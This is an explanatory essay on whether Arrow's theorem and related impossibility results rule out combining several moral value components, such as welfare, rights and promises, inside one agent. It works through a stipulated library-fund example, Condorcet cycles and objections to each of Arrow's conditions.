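# Voting inside one agent: do Arrow's theorem and related impossibility results rule out combining several moral value components?

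## Background: several values in one agent and the theorem about voting

Social choice theory studies how to turn the preferences of many people into one decision. Its most famous result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem, which shows that no procedure for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet five conditions that each look mild. Arrow had societies in mind, but a single agent can also judge its options by several standards that disagree, and one natural way to settle the disagreement is to treat each standard's ranking as a vote. The theorem may then apply to the agent too, in which case the agent might choose in circles, pay money and get nothing in return, or make decisions that can be manipulated.

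Each of those standards is a value component, meaning one source of moral evaluation inside an agent. It may be a moral theory that the agent partly believes, a criterion such as keeping promises, or a scoring system that a machine has learned from data.

### Where several components come from

Moral uncertainty is the main case. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a woman, Alice, who could spend £20 on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice may know every relevant fact about what the money would do and still not know whether she has to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. MacAskill and colleagues model such a person as having a credence, a degree of belief between zero and one, in each of several moral theories. Each theory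 assesses the options by their choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing them. A "theory" can be as narrow as a single contested consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. The framework can therefore be extended to an agent that has several criteria, though a criterion's weight is its share of influence, not its probability of being right.

Some philosophers deny that there is anything to combine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on their non-moral beliefs, but not on their moral beliefs. This view is hard to apply in practice because Alice has to decide what to do with her £20 without being able to look up the true principles.

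She could follow whichever theory she finds most probable and ignore the rest. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) argues against this with an example. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that some form of utilitarianism is right (roughly, that one should maximise total welfare) and 10 per cent sure of egoism, but divides the 90 per cent evenly among ten versions of utilitarianism. Egoism is then the most probable single theory, so by following it this person can end up doing something they are 90 per cent sure is wrong. That seems a good reason to give the less probable theories some weight.

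Developers of language models also have to combine several values in one system. They train reward models, networks that score a response as a stand-in for human judgement, and they usually want responses that are both helpful and harmless. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained fifty-four reward models, some of them specialists trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness data, and the rest trained on both. On one request involving email, the harmlessness model scored a refusal higher because it treated the request as a breach of privacy, while the helpfulness model scored the informative answer higher. Training one model on both kinds of data did not remove the conflict. Of the test items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got only 57 per cent right on helpfulness tasks and 62 per cent on harmlessness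 tasks. The test is demanding, because when two specialists disagree about a pair of responses, one of them must be right, so every such pair is counted. The models also came from the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

Other developers keep the components separate and combine them later. In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026), the training target is a weighted sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, with an adjustable weight. *Pragma-VL* (2026) describes a reward model that outputs separate scores and a weighted total. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) proposes learning one policy (a way of responding) for each reward, then merging the policies with explicit weights. The weights in these designs play the same role as Alice's credences. Two of the designs add scores and the third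 blends policies, so none of them uses voting. The difference between adding scores and counting votes will be important later.

### The moral parliament and the analogy with voting

The idea of an inner vote owes much to *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009). Bostrom imagines that every moral theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the agent does whatever the parliament decides. If an agent has 10 per cent credence in total utilitarianism and 90 per cent in egoism, the parliament would mostly look after the agent's own interests, but the utilitarian delegates could give way on most issues in return for winning on one they think especially important. The agent might then live selfishly but still give part of their income to research on existential risks, which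 threaten humanity's survival.

Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, offered this "moral parliament" as a roughly correct metaphor and admitted that it left much open. Newberry and Ord treat it as a family of proposals, because someone still has to choose the voting method and decide which questions the delegates consider.

The comparison with voting can be made more exact than a metaphor. MacAskill and colleagues translate the terms of one problem into those of the other, roughly as follows.

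| In a society | In one agent |
|---|---|
| Voters | Value components |
| A voter's preferences | A component's choiceworthiness ordering |
| Number of voters on one side | Total credence on one side |
| Voting rule | Rule for deciding under moral uncertainty |

The third row corrects for the fact that moral theories, unlike citizens, do not normally count equally. The right model is therefore a weighted vote, like the European Council's, which gives each member state votes in proportion to its population. Differences in information are harder to correct for. Social choice theorists generally assume that all voters supply the same sort of information about their preferences, but an uncertain agent may give credence to one theory that measures choiceworthiness finely and to another that only ranks options from best to worst.

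Ordinal information only ranks the options. Any numbers in the same order represent the same ranking, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 0 are equivalent. Cardinal information also fixes how large the differences between options are relative to one another, but its zero point and unit are arbitrary. If a function CW represents a theory's choiceworthiness, then so does k × CW + c, for any positive k and any c, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent temperature. Rescaling in this way preserves the ratio of one difference to another.

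MacAskill and colleagues think that Kant's ethics is plausibly an ordinal theory. It ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but they think it makes no sense to ask which gap is wider. Utilitarianism in its usual form is cardinal, because the way it ranks gambles determines the relative sizes of such gaps. If rescuing one person for certain is as choiceworthy as an even chance of rescuing two people or nobody, then the difference in choiceworthiness between rescuing nobody and rescuing one must equal the difference between rescuing one and rescuing two.

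Cardinal scores alone do not allow intertheoretic comparisons, which are statements that a difference on one component's scale is larger or smaller than a difference on another's. Each component has its own arbitrary unit, so a gap of 10 on one scale cannot be compared with a gap of 5 on another without a reason for aligning the scales in a particular way.

### The library fund case

The running example is an invented agent with three options. It can take money from a stranger's idle account to buy medicine (A), buy medicine with money it had promised to spend on a library (B), or build the library (C). The agent has three value components, welfare, rights and promises, and each scores the options on its own scale.

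| Component | Credence | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.40 | 10 | 2 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Rights | 0.35 | 0 | 10 | 9 | B, C, A |
| Promises | 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 10 | C, A, B |

The scores are stipulated but plausible. On welfare, medicine scores higher than a library. On rights, the theft scores far below the other two options, which score about the same. On promises, the library scores highest, and spending the promised fund on something else scores lower than leaving it alone. The last column lists each row's options from highest score to lowest.

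Now let the components vote on each pair of options, with credences as votes.

- A against B: welfare and promises rank A higher, rights ranks B higher. A wins by 0.65 to 0.35.
- B against C: welfare and rights rank B higher, promises ranks C higher. B wins by 0.75 to 0.25.
- C against A: rights and promises rank C higher, welfare ranks A higher. C wins by 0.60 to 0.40.

Each component ranks the options consistently, but the agent as a whole prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the paradox in 1785. Whichever option the agent chooses, components that together hold most of the credence prefer another one.

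The same cycle arises whenever each component has less than half of the credence, because each of the three votes sets two components against one, and the two together then outweigh the third. If credence in welfare rose to 0.51, the cycle would disappear, but only because welfare would then win every vote, however strongly the other two components favoured the alternative.

MacAskill and colleagues give an example of this pattern. A manager choosing among three job applicants has 30 per cent credence in a form of virtue theory, 30 per cent in a view that looks only at qualifications and 40 per cent in a view that looks to the benefit of society, and these views produce the same three rotated rankings. Psychologists had long before found that people asked to choose between options two at a time often gave circular answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia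 of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes Kenneth May's 1954 explanation, which was that people prefer whichever option is better on more of their criteria and so reproduce the voting paradox within themselves.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests that Arrow's theorem is no cause for alarm when applied to an individual, because everybody knows that people are not always rational. It models a person as the product of many social influences and gives the example of someone choosing a holiday. Their health-conscious side ranks the beach over the mountains, their adventurous side ranks the mountains over a foreign city, and their intellectual side ranks the city over the beach. (This is not quite a vote, since a different side of the person settles each pair.) This view may well be right as a description of people, but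 it is not much help to someone who has to design an agent, or to an agent that would like to choose well.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem limits how much we can gain by replacing majority voting with another rule to avoid the cycle.

Let X be the set of options, and number the components from 1 to n. Each component i has a ranking Rᵢ of the options in X, possibly with ties. A list of all the components' rankings, ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩, is a profile. A rule f takes a profile and returns an overall relation among the options. Arrow asked for a rule with these properties:

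- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- **A complete and transitive overall ranking.** The result always orders all the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle.
- **Pareto.** If every component prefers one option to another, so does the agent.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).** The overall ranking of two options depends only on how the components rank those two.
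- **Non-dictatorship.** No component is such that the agent shares its every strict preference, whatever the rankings of the others.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule f has all five properties if there are more than two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states it for two or more individuals, and Arrow assumed that their number is finite. His 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, contains the original proof.

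IIA is the least familiar of the five conditions. In the library fund case, rights and promises put C above A, while welfare puts A above C. Under IIA, the agent's ranking of A and C can depend on these comparisons but not on where any component puts B.

Arrow's theorem is about rules, not single decisions. With ties allowed, there are 13 ways to rank three options, so a rule for three components has to handle 13³, or 2,197, profiles. It may work well on most of them, but Arrow proved that it cannot keep all five properties across the whole set. Weighted majority voting with the credences from the library fund case has four of the properties but does not guarantee a transitive ranking. Changing the weights does not help, because none of the five properties requires the components to count equally. If one component has more than half of the credence, the ranking becomes transitive again, but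 that component is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

The rule f also takes only rankings as input. If C's score on rights were 1 instead of 9, the moral situation would seem very different, but f would return the same answer because the order would still be B, C, A. Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

### The objection, step by step

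The case against voting inside one agent comes partly from people who like the idea. Newberry and Ord, who defend the moral parliament, concede that it inherits Condorcet's paradox from voting theory, and they call the resulting intransitivity a major theoretical defect. They add that a parliament which takes up decisions one by one can produce a dominated sequence, a series of choices that every component ranks below another series that was available. They also note a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, according to which most voting systems reward voters who misrepresent their preferences. Put together with Arrow's theorem, these points make an argument:

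1. An agent that combines several value components faces the same formal problem as a society that combines its members' preferences, and its rule ought to meet Arrow's conditions.
2. The components supply only rankings, or else scores that nobody can compare from one component to another.
3. With such inputs and more than two options, no rule meets all of Arrow's conditions.
4. If the rule gives up the transitive overall ranking, the agent will sometimes choose in cycles. It is then open to dominated sequences and to money pumps, series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent and that leave it with what it had at the start minus its payments.
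5. If the rule keeps the transitive ranking, the agent's decisions are open to manipulation, because a component can sometimes get a result it ranks higher when its reported ranking is false.
6. An agent with a single value component has none of these problems.
7. Therefore an agent should not combine several value components by anything like a vote. It should act on one.

Premise 3 is a mathematical result. Arrow proved it for rankings, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen extended it in 1970 to cardinal scores that cannot be compared between individuals. The other premises are claims about agents, so someone could accept every theorem in social choice theory and still reject any of them.

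Premises 1 and 7 are also in tension. In the library fund case, the simplest way to act on one component is to pick the one with the most credence, which is welfare. The agent then takes the stranger's money, although components with 0.60 of its credence rank this below building the library. A rule that always follows welfare is a dictatorship, which premise 1 forbids. Anyone who presses the objection needs to explain why an agent should give up non-dictatorship rather than one of the other four conditions.

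## Checking whether Arrow's conditions hold inside one agent

The objection to inner voting assumes that a single agent ought to meet Arrow's conditions, and some writers agree that the theorem carries over. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause argued this in a 1986 essay, "Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker", which treats the self as a collection of aspects, each with its own preference ordering. In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (1991), the philosopher Gregory Kavka challenged the common assumption that the theory of individual choice is much less problematic than the theory of collective choice, and argued that a person whose values conflict can face Arrow's problem too.

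Samir Okasha made a similar argument about science in 2011. Thomas Kuhn had listed five criteria for choosing between scientific theories (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) and held that no single procedure for combining them is the correct one, because scientists interpret and weight them differently. Okasha treated each criterion as a voter and applied Arrow's theorem. Kuhn thought that scientists had several procedures to choose from, but the theorem implies that they have none, as Gaertner (2018) points out in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*. Okasha's critics each rejected one of the theorem's conditions, much as economists had done after 1951, and most of their responses can also be tried on moral values.

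### The proof

Arrow's theorem has a short proof, which follows the power of a set of components to settle the agent's ranking. Take two options, x and y, and a set M of components. The philosopher Christian List, in *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, defines two degrees of power:

- M is almost decisive for x against y if the agent prefers x whenever every component in M ranks x above y and every component outside M ranks y above x.
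- M is decisive for x against y if the agent prefers x whenever every component in M ranks x above y, no matter how the components outside M rank them.

A dictator is a single component that is decisive for every pair of options. Suppose there are at least three options and a rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except perhaps non-dictatorship.

1. By Pareto, the set of all components is decisive for every pair.

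2. If M is almost decisive for one pair, it is decisive for every pair. Say M is almost decisive for x against y, and let z be a third option. Consider a profile in which the components in M rank x, then y, then z, while the others put y above both x and z and rank x against z in any way at all. By unrestricted domain, the rule has to handle this profile. The agent prefers x to y because M is almost decisive, and prefers y to z by Pareto, so by transitivity it prefers x to z. By IIA, that preference depends only on how the components rank x and z. M ranked x above z and the others were free to do anything, so M is decisive for x against z. A second profile, in which M ranks z, then x, then y, and the others put x below both y and z, shows in the same way that M is decisive for z against y. Repeating these two moves reaches every pair.

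3. If M is decisive and has at least two members, some smaller part of M is decisive too. Split M into two parts, M₁ and M₂. By unrestricted domain, M₁ may rank x, y, z, while M₂ ranks y, z, x and any remaining components rank z, x, y. All of M ranks y above z, so the agent prefers y to z. Because the overall ranking is complete, the agent either prefers x to z or ranks z at least as high as x. If it prefers x to z, it follows M₁ against everything else, so by IIA M₁ is almost decisive for x against z. If it does not, then by transitivity it prefers y to x, which means following M₂ against everything else, and M₂ is almost decisive for y against x. By step 2, whichever part it is will be decisive for every pair.

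4. The number of components is finite, so repeated splitting ends with one decisive component. This is a dictator, and non-dictatorship fails.

The three rankings in step 3 are those of the library fund case. Let M₁ be welfare and M₂ be rights, and let promises be the remaining component. Suppose the agent follows welfare and rights whenever they agree. Both rank B above C, so the agent prefers B to C. If it also prefers A to C, it has followed welfare alone against rights and promises. If not, it has to prefer B to A, and then it has followed rights alone against welfare and promises.

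That may be sensible in a single case. The problem comes from steps 2 and 3 together. IIA requires the same verdict in every profile where the components divide over that pair in the same way, and transitivity then requires the agent to follow welfare on all the other pairs too. An agent that could judge each profile separately could follow welfare here without having to follow it anywhere else.

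### Unrestricted domain

Arrow wanted a rule that people could choose before they knew anyone's tastes, and he assumed that people are free to form their tastes independently of one another. Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that moral values are different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of her argument was that a moral criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way, whereas a person can change their mind about them. Welfare ranks medicine above the library because of what medicine does for people. That order could reverse only if the facts were different, and the agent would then be looking at different options. Hurley also held that one person's values depend on each other in ways that separate people's preferences do not. For example, how far a promise binds may depend on whether somebody used threats to obtain it, which is a matter of rights. If Hurley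 is right, some of the 2,197 profiles for three components and three options could never occur, and it makes little sense to demand that a rule handle them.

Michael Morreau replied to Okasha in much the same way, arguing that the rankings produced by the criteria for choosing theories do not vary enough to justify the condition. Okasha had already considered a version of this argument, based on the observation that simpler theories are often less accurate, but did not think it offered a general way to avoid the impossibility result.

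Hurley's point seems right for a fully specified moral theory. It is much weaker for a learned scoring system, because retraining can reverse its ranking of the same two responses, and developers often decide how to combine the scores before they know what the scores will be. Arrow's own reason for the condition was very similar. Even a person with fixed moral theories may be unsure what they imply in a particular case, and would want a rule that still works well if their first reading turns out to be wrong. Restricting the domain slightly does not avoid the theorem, because the proof needs only three options that the components can rank in any order, even if the agent has hundreds of options.

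In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of Arrow's result for a single fixed profile, so the components' rankings need not vary. They could not use IIA, which compares one profile with another, so they used a neutrality condition, under which the agent must rank x against y as it ranks z against w if the components divide over both pairs in exactly the same way. These theorems still require the components to rank different options in sufficiently varied ways within the one profile.

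In the library fund case, for example, neutrality has no effect when A, B and C are the only options, because the components divide differently over each of the three pairs. The agent could rank A first, C second and B third without breaking any of the conditions, even though no component has this ranking. Suppose there are also three more options, which the same components rank as follows.

| Component | Ranking of the new options |
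|---|---|
| Welfare | F, D, E |
| Rights | F, E, D |
| Promises | E, F, D |

The agent followed welfare alone when it ranked A above C. Only welfare ranks D above E, so neutrality requires the agent to prefer D to E. The agent followed promises alone when it ranked C above B. Only promises rank E above F, so neutrality also requires it to prefer E to F. By transitivity, it must then prefer D to F. But every component ranks F above D, so this preference violates Pareto, which rules out the ranking A, C, B. Given enough variety among the options, the agent can meet all these conditions only by following one component throughout.

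Defenders of voting can reject neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the usual objection to neutrality with Peter and Paul, who each want more money for themselves. Paul favours and Peter opposes any transfer from Peter to Paul, whether it takes from rich Peter to feed poor Paul or from poor Peter to buy rich Paul another luxury car. A neutral rule must therefore give both transfers the same verdict. This objection is powerful in a society, where people's preferences leave out much that matters morally. It has less force inside an agent, because if none of the agent's components reflects a morally important difference between two choices, the agent is missing a component.

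The rankings leave out strength of preference, and a neutral rule treats a slight preference, such as the rights component's for B over C, the same as a strong one. So an agent that knows how strongly its components favour each option has a good reason to reject neutrality. An agent whose components only rank the options will find neutrality harder to reject, though Hurley thought that the single-profile theorems also rest on conditions that clash with supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ in value without differing in some other respect.

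### Rankings that share a structure

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always yields an ordering when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line. Preferences are single-peaked when each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes an option less the further it is from that point. Suppose three bears have to agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby likes it warm, with hot as second choice. The winner is the favourite of the voter in the middle, which here is Baby's warm porridge. For weighted components, the odd number matters only because it rules out ties, and ties can't occur in the library fund case because no combination of the credences adds up to exactly half.

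With three options and no ties, the rankings are single-peaked on some line if and only if at least one option never comes last. In the library fund case they are not single-peaked, because welfare ranks C last, rights ranks A last and promises ranks B last. A small change would make them so. If promises scored spending the library money above leaving it alone, its ranking would be C, B, A, and B would never come last. B would then beat A by 0.60 to 0.40 and C by 0.75 to 0.25, so there would be no cycle.

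The bears' rankings fit along one line that they all recognise, and they disagree about where to stop on it. An agent cannot count on this, because welfare, rights and promises are different standards of what matters, and there is no obvious reason why rankings based on them should fit along one line.

Engineers have had a similar argument about design criteria. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson claimed in 1999 that Arrow's theorem does not apply to these criteria, since nearly every requirement in engineering takes the form "less is better", "more is better" or "closer to the target is better". Gaertner answers with four designs, a to d, in order of increasing power. They rank a, b, c, d by weight; c, b, d, a by power relative to weight; and d, a, b, c by cost. Each ranking is reasonable, but together they are not single-peaked, and designs a, b and d reproduce the cyclic pattern of the library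 fund case. A single engineer using three ordinary criteria can therefore face the same cycle as Condorcet's voters.

Agreement within each value does not solve the problem either. List examines a group whose members rank industrial policies separately for economic growth, employment and ecological sustainability. Even if the members' rankings are single-peaked within each dimension, any rule that meets Pareto and IIA and always gives an ordering makes one dimension dominant. If everyone ranks one policy above another on that dimension, the group ranking does too, whatever the members think on the other two. The same structure could arise in an agent that gave credence to several versions of welfare, several of rights and several of promises. Making the rankings within each family single-peaked would not remove the conflict between families. List observes that a fixed order of priority among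 dimensions may be acceptable where people agree on it, but that they often disagree more about priorities than about anything else.

### Transitivity and Pareto

In 1954 the economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow had imposed on groups a standard of rationality meant for individuals. A society is not a person, so perhaps we shouldn't expect its majority preferences to form a coherent ordering. Even if this objection holds for societies, it doesn't exempt a single agent from the standard, because the agent is an individual and Buchanan thought individuals should meet it.

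Someone could object that people are less unified than this suggests. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* predicts that people will change their minds and fail to follow through on earlier choices. When the context does not favour one influence over another, a person may go back and forth until they run out of time and have to decide. Someone building an agent to handle a stranger's bank account would presumably want to prevent this.

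Arrow later gave a different reason for transitivity, which was that the final choice should not depend on the path the agent takes to it. Charles Plott worked this idea out in 1973. Suppose the agent sorts its options into small groups, picks a winner from each and then chooses among the winners. In the library fund case, with weighted majorities deciding each pair, the sorting settles everything:

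- If the agent starts with the pairs A–B and B–C, the winners are A and B, and it ends up choosing A.
- If it starts with A–C and B–C, the winners are C and B, and it chooses B.
- If it starts with A–B and A–C, the winners are A and C, and it chooses C.

The agent's choice among taking the stranger's money, spending the library fund and building the library depends only on how it grouped the options. Cyclic preferences also expose it to money pumps.

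Transitive strict preference is enough for path independence, though, even if indifference is not transitive. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that this weaker requirement is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions, but he also said that few people would like the resulting rule. Allan Gibbard explained why: every rule of this kind creates an oligarchy, a group of components that can impose any strict preference its members all share. Each member can also veto any strict preference that goes against its own.

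Suppose that all three components in the library fund case belong to the oligarchy. They do not all agree on any pair of options, so at least one of them vetoes each possible preference, and the agent is indifferent between theft, a broken promise and a library. If only welfare and rights belong, the agent prefers B to C, because both components do, but is indifferent between A and B and between A and C. An oligarch's veto also does not depend on the agent's credence in it, so one with 1 per cent credence can block a preference as effectively as one with 60 per cent.

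An even weaker demand is that strict preferences never form a cycle. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that this still leaves somebody with a veto, provided that there are at least four voters and that any extra support for an option is enough to break a tie in its favour. Kretz and Puppe (2025) find a similar pattern in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, where they don't assume an underlying preference relation and use only what gets chosen from each menu of options. They combine individuals' choices into group choices and apply the same consistency requirements to both. If choices must be path independent, the possible rules are oligarchic. Under another requirement, expansion, an option chosen from each of two menus must be chosen from the combined menu. With at least four options, expansion alone produces a dictator for every menu except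 the largest. Quota rules, under which an option is choosable if enough individuals would choose it, are possible only without expansion.

These results assume an independence condition stronger than Arrow's, so they do not cover every rule an agent might use. Still, they suggest that an agent gains little by relaxing transitivity slightly. To avoid dictators and vetoes, it has to relax its standards a great deal, and its choices from different menus may then not be very consistent with one another.

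The Pareto condition seems reasonable inside one agent, because if welfare, rights and promises all favour one option over another, the agent has no value that favours the other. Sen showed that in a society, Pareto can conflict with the idea that each person's own preference should prevail within a private sphere, but value components have no private sphere. A designer who thinks the agent should sometimes go against all its components probably has in mind a further value that should be added as a component.

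### Following a single theory

Non-dictatorship is appealing largely because letting one citizen decide everything is unfair to the others. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this reason does not carry over to moral theories, since it is possible to be unfair to a person but not to a theory. An agent that ignores its credence in rights does not wrong the theory, though it may wrong a stranger if it takes their money as a result. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, following Steedman and Krause, compares someone ruled by a single influence to a fanatic. The comparison has some force, but it is not an argument for requiring non-dictatorship inside one agent.

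The technical meaning of "dictator" is less alarming when the rankings are fixed. Aanund Hylland noted that with only one profile, a dictator is just someone whose preferences happen to match the group's, which may mean only that they were on the winning side every time. Suppose the agent considers all three components carefully and ranks B first, then C, then A. This matches the rights component's ranking, so rights is a dictator in the single-profile sense, even though it did not determine the result alone.

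Some people also want one value to take absolute priority. In the debate about science, Marcel Weber proposed that fruitfulness should be a dictator among Kuhn's criteria. Okasha considered giving that role to accuracy but decided against it. A designer who believes that rights always come before welfare and promises will want the agent to rank B first, even though this makes rights a dictator.

My Favourite Theory, the policy of following whichever theory has the most credence, is a different kind of dictatorship, because it puts a theory in charge for its probability rather than its importance. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that the policy gives consistent choices over time without comparing values across theories. It also argues that the policy's main rivals either are vulnerable to moral versions of money pumps or need a non-arbitrary way to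 make such comparisons.

Their full version adds two repairs. First, if two theories tie for most credence, the agent may not switch to the one it has violated more recently. This is meant to stop someone evenly split over abortion from sabotaging a clinic one day and punishing themselves for it the next. Second, if the favourite theory permits several options, the next most credible theory chooses among them, and so on down the list. Neither repair makes a difference in the library fund case, because welfare alone has the most credence and it ranks the options without ties.

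The main objection is that the agent's choice can depend on how it counts theories, as in Newberry and Ord's example of egoism and the ten versions of utilitarianism. Suppose the agent notices that its credence in welfare is divided between two versions, one that counts the suffering of animals and one that does not, with 0.20 in each. Both still rank A, B, C. But rights, at 0.35, is now the favourite theory, so the agent switches from A to B without learning anything new about medicine, theft or libraries.

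Gustafsson and Torpman count two theories as one if the agent is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different things. This makes the count less arbitrary, but MacAskill and colleagues think it creates a worse problem, because views that differ only in very rare cases still count separately. They imagine Tracy, who has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 slightly different versions of the view that benefits to the worse off matter more. All 98 versions favour an equal distribution in the choice before her, but she has to follow utilitarianism and choose the unequal one.

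Gustafsson replied that this objection assumes that conscientious people never do what they are almost certain is wrong, and that this principle itself leads to dominated sequences of choices. MacAskill and colleagues deny that they need the principle. Their own approach violates it, because it sometimes accepts a very probable minor wrong to avoid a less probable grave one. They find it implausible that an agent who cannot compare stakes across theories should let 2 per cent of its credence outweigh the other 98.

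One could avoid the counting problem by adding up the credence in all the theories that favour each option, then choosing the option most likely to be right. Tracy would then choose the equal distribution. MacAskill and colleagues also reject this rule, using a case that requires only rankings. A judge is very confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot and kill several people if the court acquits him. The judge can convict him, acquit him or order a retrial.

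| Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| 0.34 | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| 0.31 | Acquit, retrial, convict |

Conviction comes first on the most probable theory and is also the option most likely to be right, so the judge would convict under both approaches. But a retrial is almost as likely to be right, and the judge is certain that it is at least second best. In pairwise votes it beats conviction by 0.65 to 0.35 and acquittal by 0.69 to 0.31. Ordering a retrial therefore looks like the better decision, for reasons unrelated to fairness between theories. An agent that considers only top choices, or only its favourite theory, ignores information relevant to what it should do. That seems a good enough reason to keep non-dictatorship for an agent that does not already believe one value should always win.

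The main attraction of letting one theory act as dictator was consistency over time, but Gustafsson, one of the approach's two defenders, has since had doubts. His *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) argues that the approach sometimes prescribes a sequence of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices. Christian Tarsney had suggested a coarser version, in which the agent first combines the theories it can compare with one another and then follows the most credible group. The argument also counts against this version when all the theories in question belong to different groups. An agent that accepts a dictator may therefore not get the consistency that was supposed to make up for having one.

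### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The proof relies heavily on IIA, which has surprisingly little support. Arrow first defended it with the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in, arguing that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. But the death changes only the available options, whereas IIA is about what happens when preferences change and the options stay the same. Arrow also argued that people's preferences among options they cannot have are impossible to observe. Inside an agent this is often false, because one can usually work out how utilitarianism, for example, ranks an unavailable option.

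Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, traces the independence of irrelevant alternatives condition to the influence of logical positivism on mid-twentieth-century economists and calls it an unfortunate idea to impose on any ethical method of combining preferences. People's actual choices can also violate the condition. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* notes that adding an irrelevant alternative can reverse a person's preference between two other options.

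Others have defended IIA as a protection against strategic voting, since a rule that violates it can reward voters for misreporting where they rank a third option. MacAskill and colleagues think this problem does not arise under moral uncertainty, because the agent knows what its theories imply and can use their real rankings. Their argument looks sound for a person weighing moral theories, but a scoring system that learns during training might need separate treatment.

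Gerry Mackie objects to the word "irrelevant" in "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA). In the 2000 American presidential election, it seems reasonable for a comparison of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But IIA also requires the comparison to ignore what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

In the library fund case, the agent could also consider B's position when it compares A with C. Welfare ranks B between them, whereas rights and promises rank C directly above A. This is a weak sign that welfare separates A and C more widely than the other components do. Davide Rizza argued against Okasha that Arrow's theorem loses its relevance to theory choice once scientists use this sort of information about which options lie between others, which IIA prevents them from using. Ranking rules that count positions avoid Arrow's result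 by using this information.

IIA comes in two forms. Kretz and Puppe stress that Arrow's original condition was about choice from a menu. If the individuals' rankings of the options on a menu stay the same, the group's choice from that menu must stay the same too. This allows the group to consider every option on the menu at once. It becomes a condition on pairs of options only if we also assume that all choices come from a single preference relation. An agent could therefore keep Arrow's original condition and still let B influence its choice between A and C whenever B is available, if it accepts that its choices from different menus may not always fit one ranking.

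The remaining arguments for the pairwise condition, independence, are mostly practical. Kretz and Puppe describe it as a way to use less information. An agent that respects it can compare two options without first listing everything else it might do, which matters when the list is long or somebody else writes it. Without independence, whether the agent takes the stranger's money or builds the library could depend on whether someone listed "buy medicine with the library fund" as one option or as three, one for each pharmacy.

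## Testing for cycles and what they cost

Weighted majority voting produces cycles for some combinations of rankings, as in the library fund case. Arrow's theorem leaves open how often cycles occur and how much harm they do.

### Finding a cycle

A designer can check any particular case as follows.

1. For each pair of options x and y, add up the credences of the components that rank x above y. Option x beats option y if this total is greater than the total for y above x.
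2. Remove any option that no remaining option beats. Repeat until nothing more can go.
3. If all the options have gone, there is no cycle. If some are left, each of them loses to another that is left, so moving from any option to one that beats it, again and again, eventually leads round a loop.

The first step gives this table for the library fund case. Each entry is the total credence in components that rank the row's option above the column's.

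| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.35 | – | 0.75 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | – |

Every column has an entry above one half, so every option loses to something and the second step cannot remove any of them.

Another way to check many options for a cycle is to look at every set of three. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that this is enough if no votes are tied, because any cycle then contains a cycle of three options. With ties, this check can miss a cycle. If w beats x, x beats y, y beats z and z beats w, while the other two pairs are tied, there is a cycle of four but none of three. The removal procedure works with or without ties.

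An agent can have both a cycle and a clear winner. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three of a language model's four responses form a cycle, but small majorities prefer the fourth to each of them. An agent choosing among all four should pick the fourth, and the cycle matters only if that response is unavailable. The procedure detects both the winner and the cycle, because it removes the winner first and then cannot remove any of the other three.

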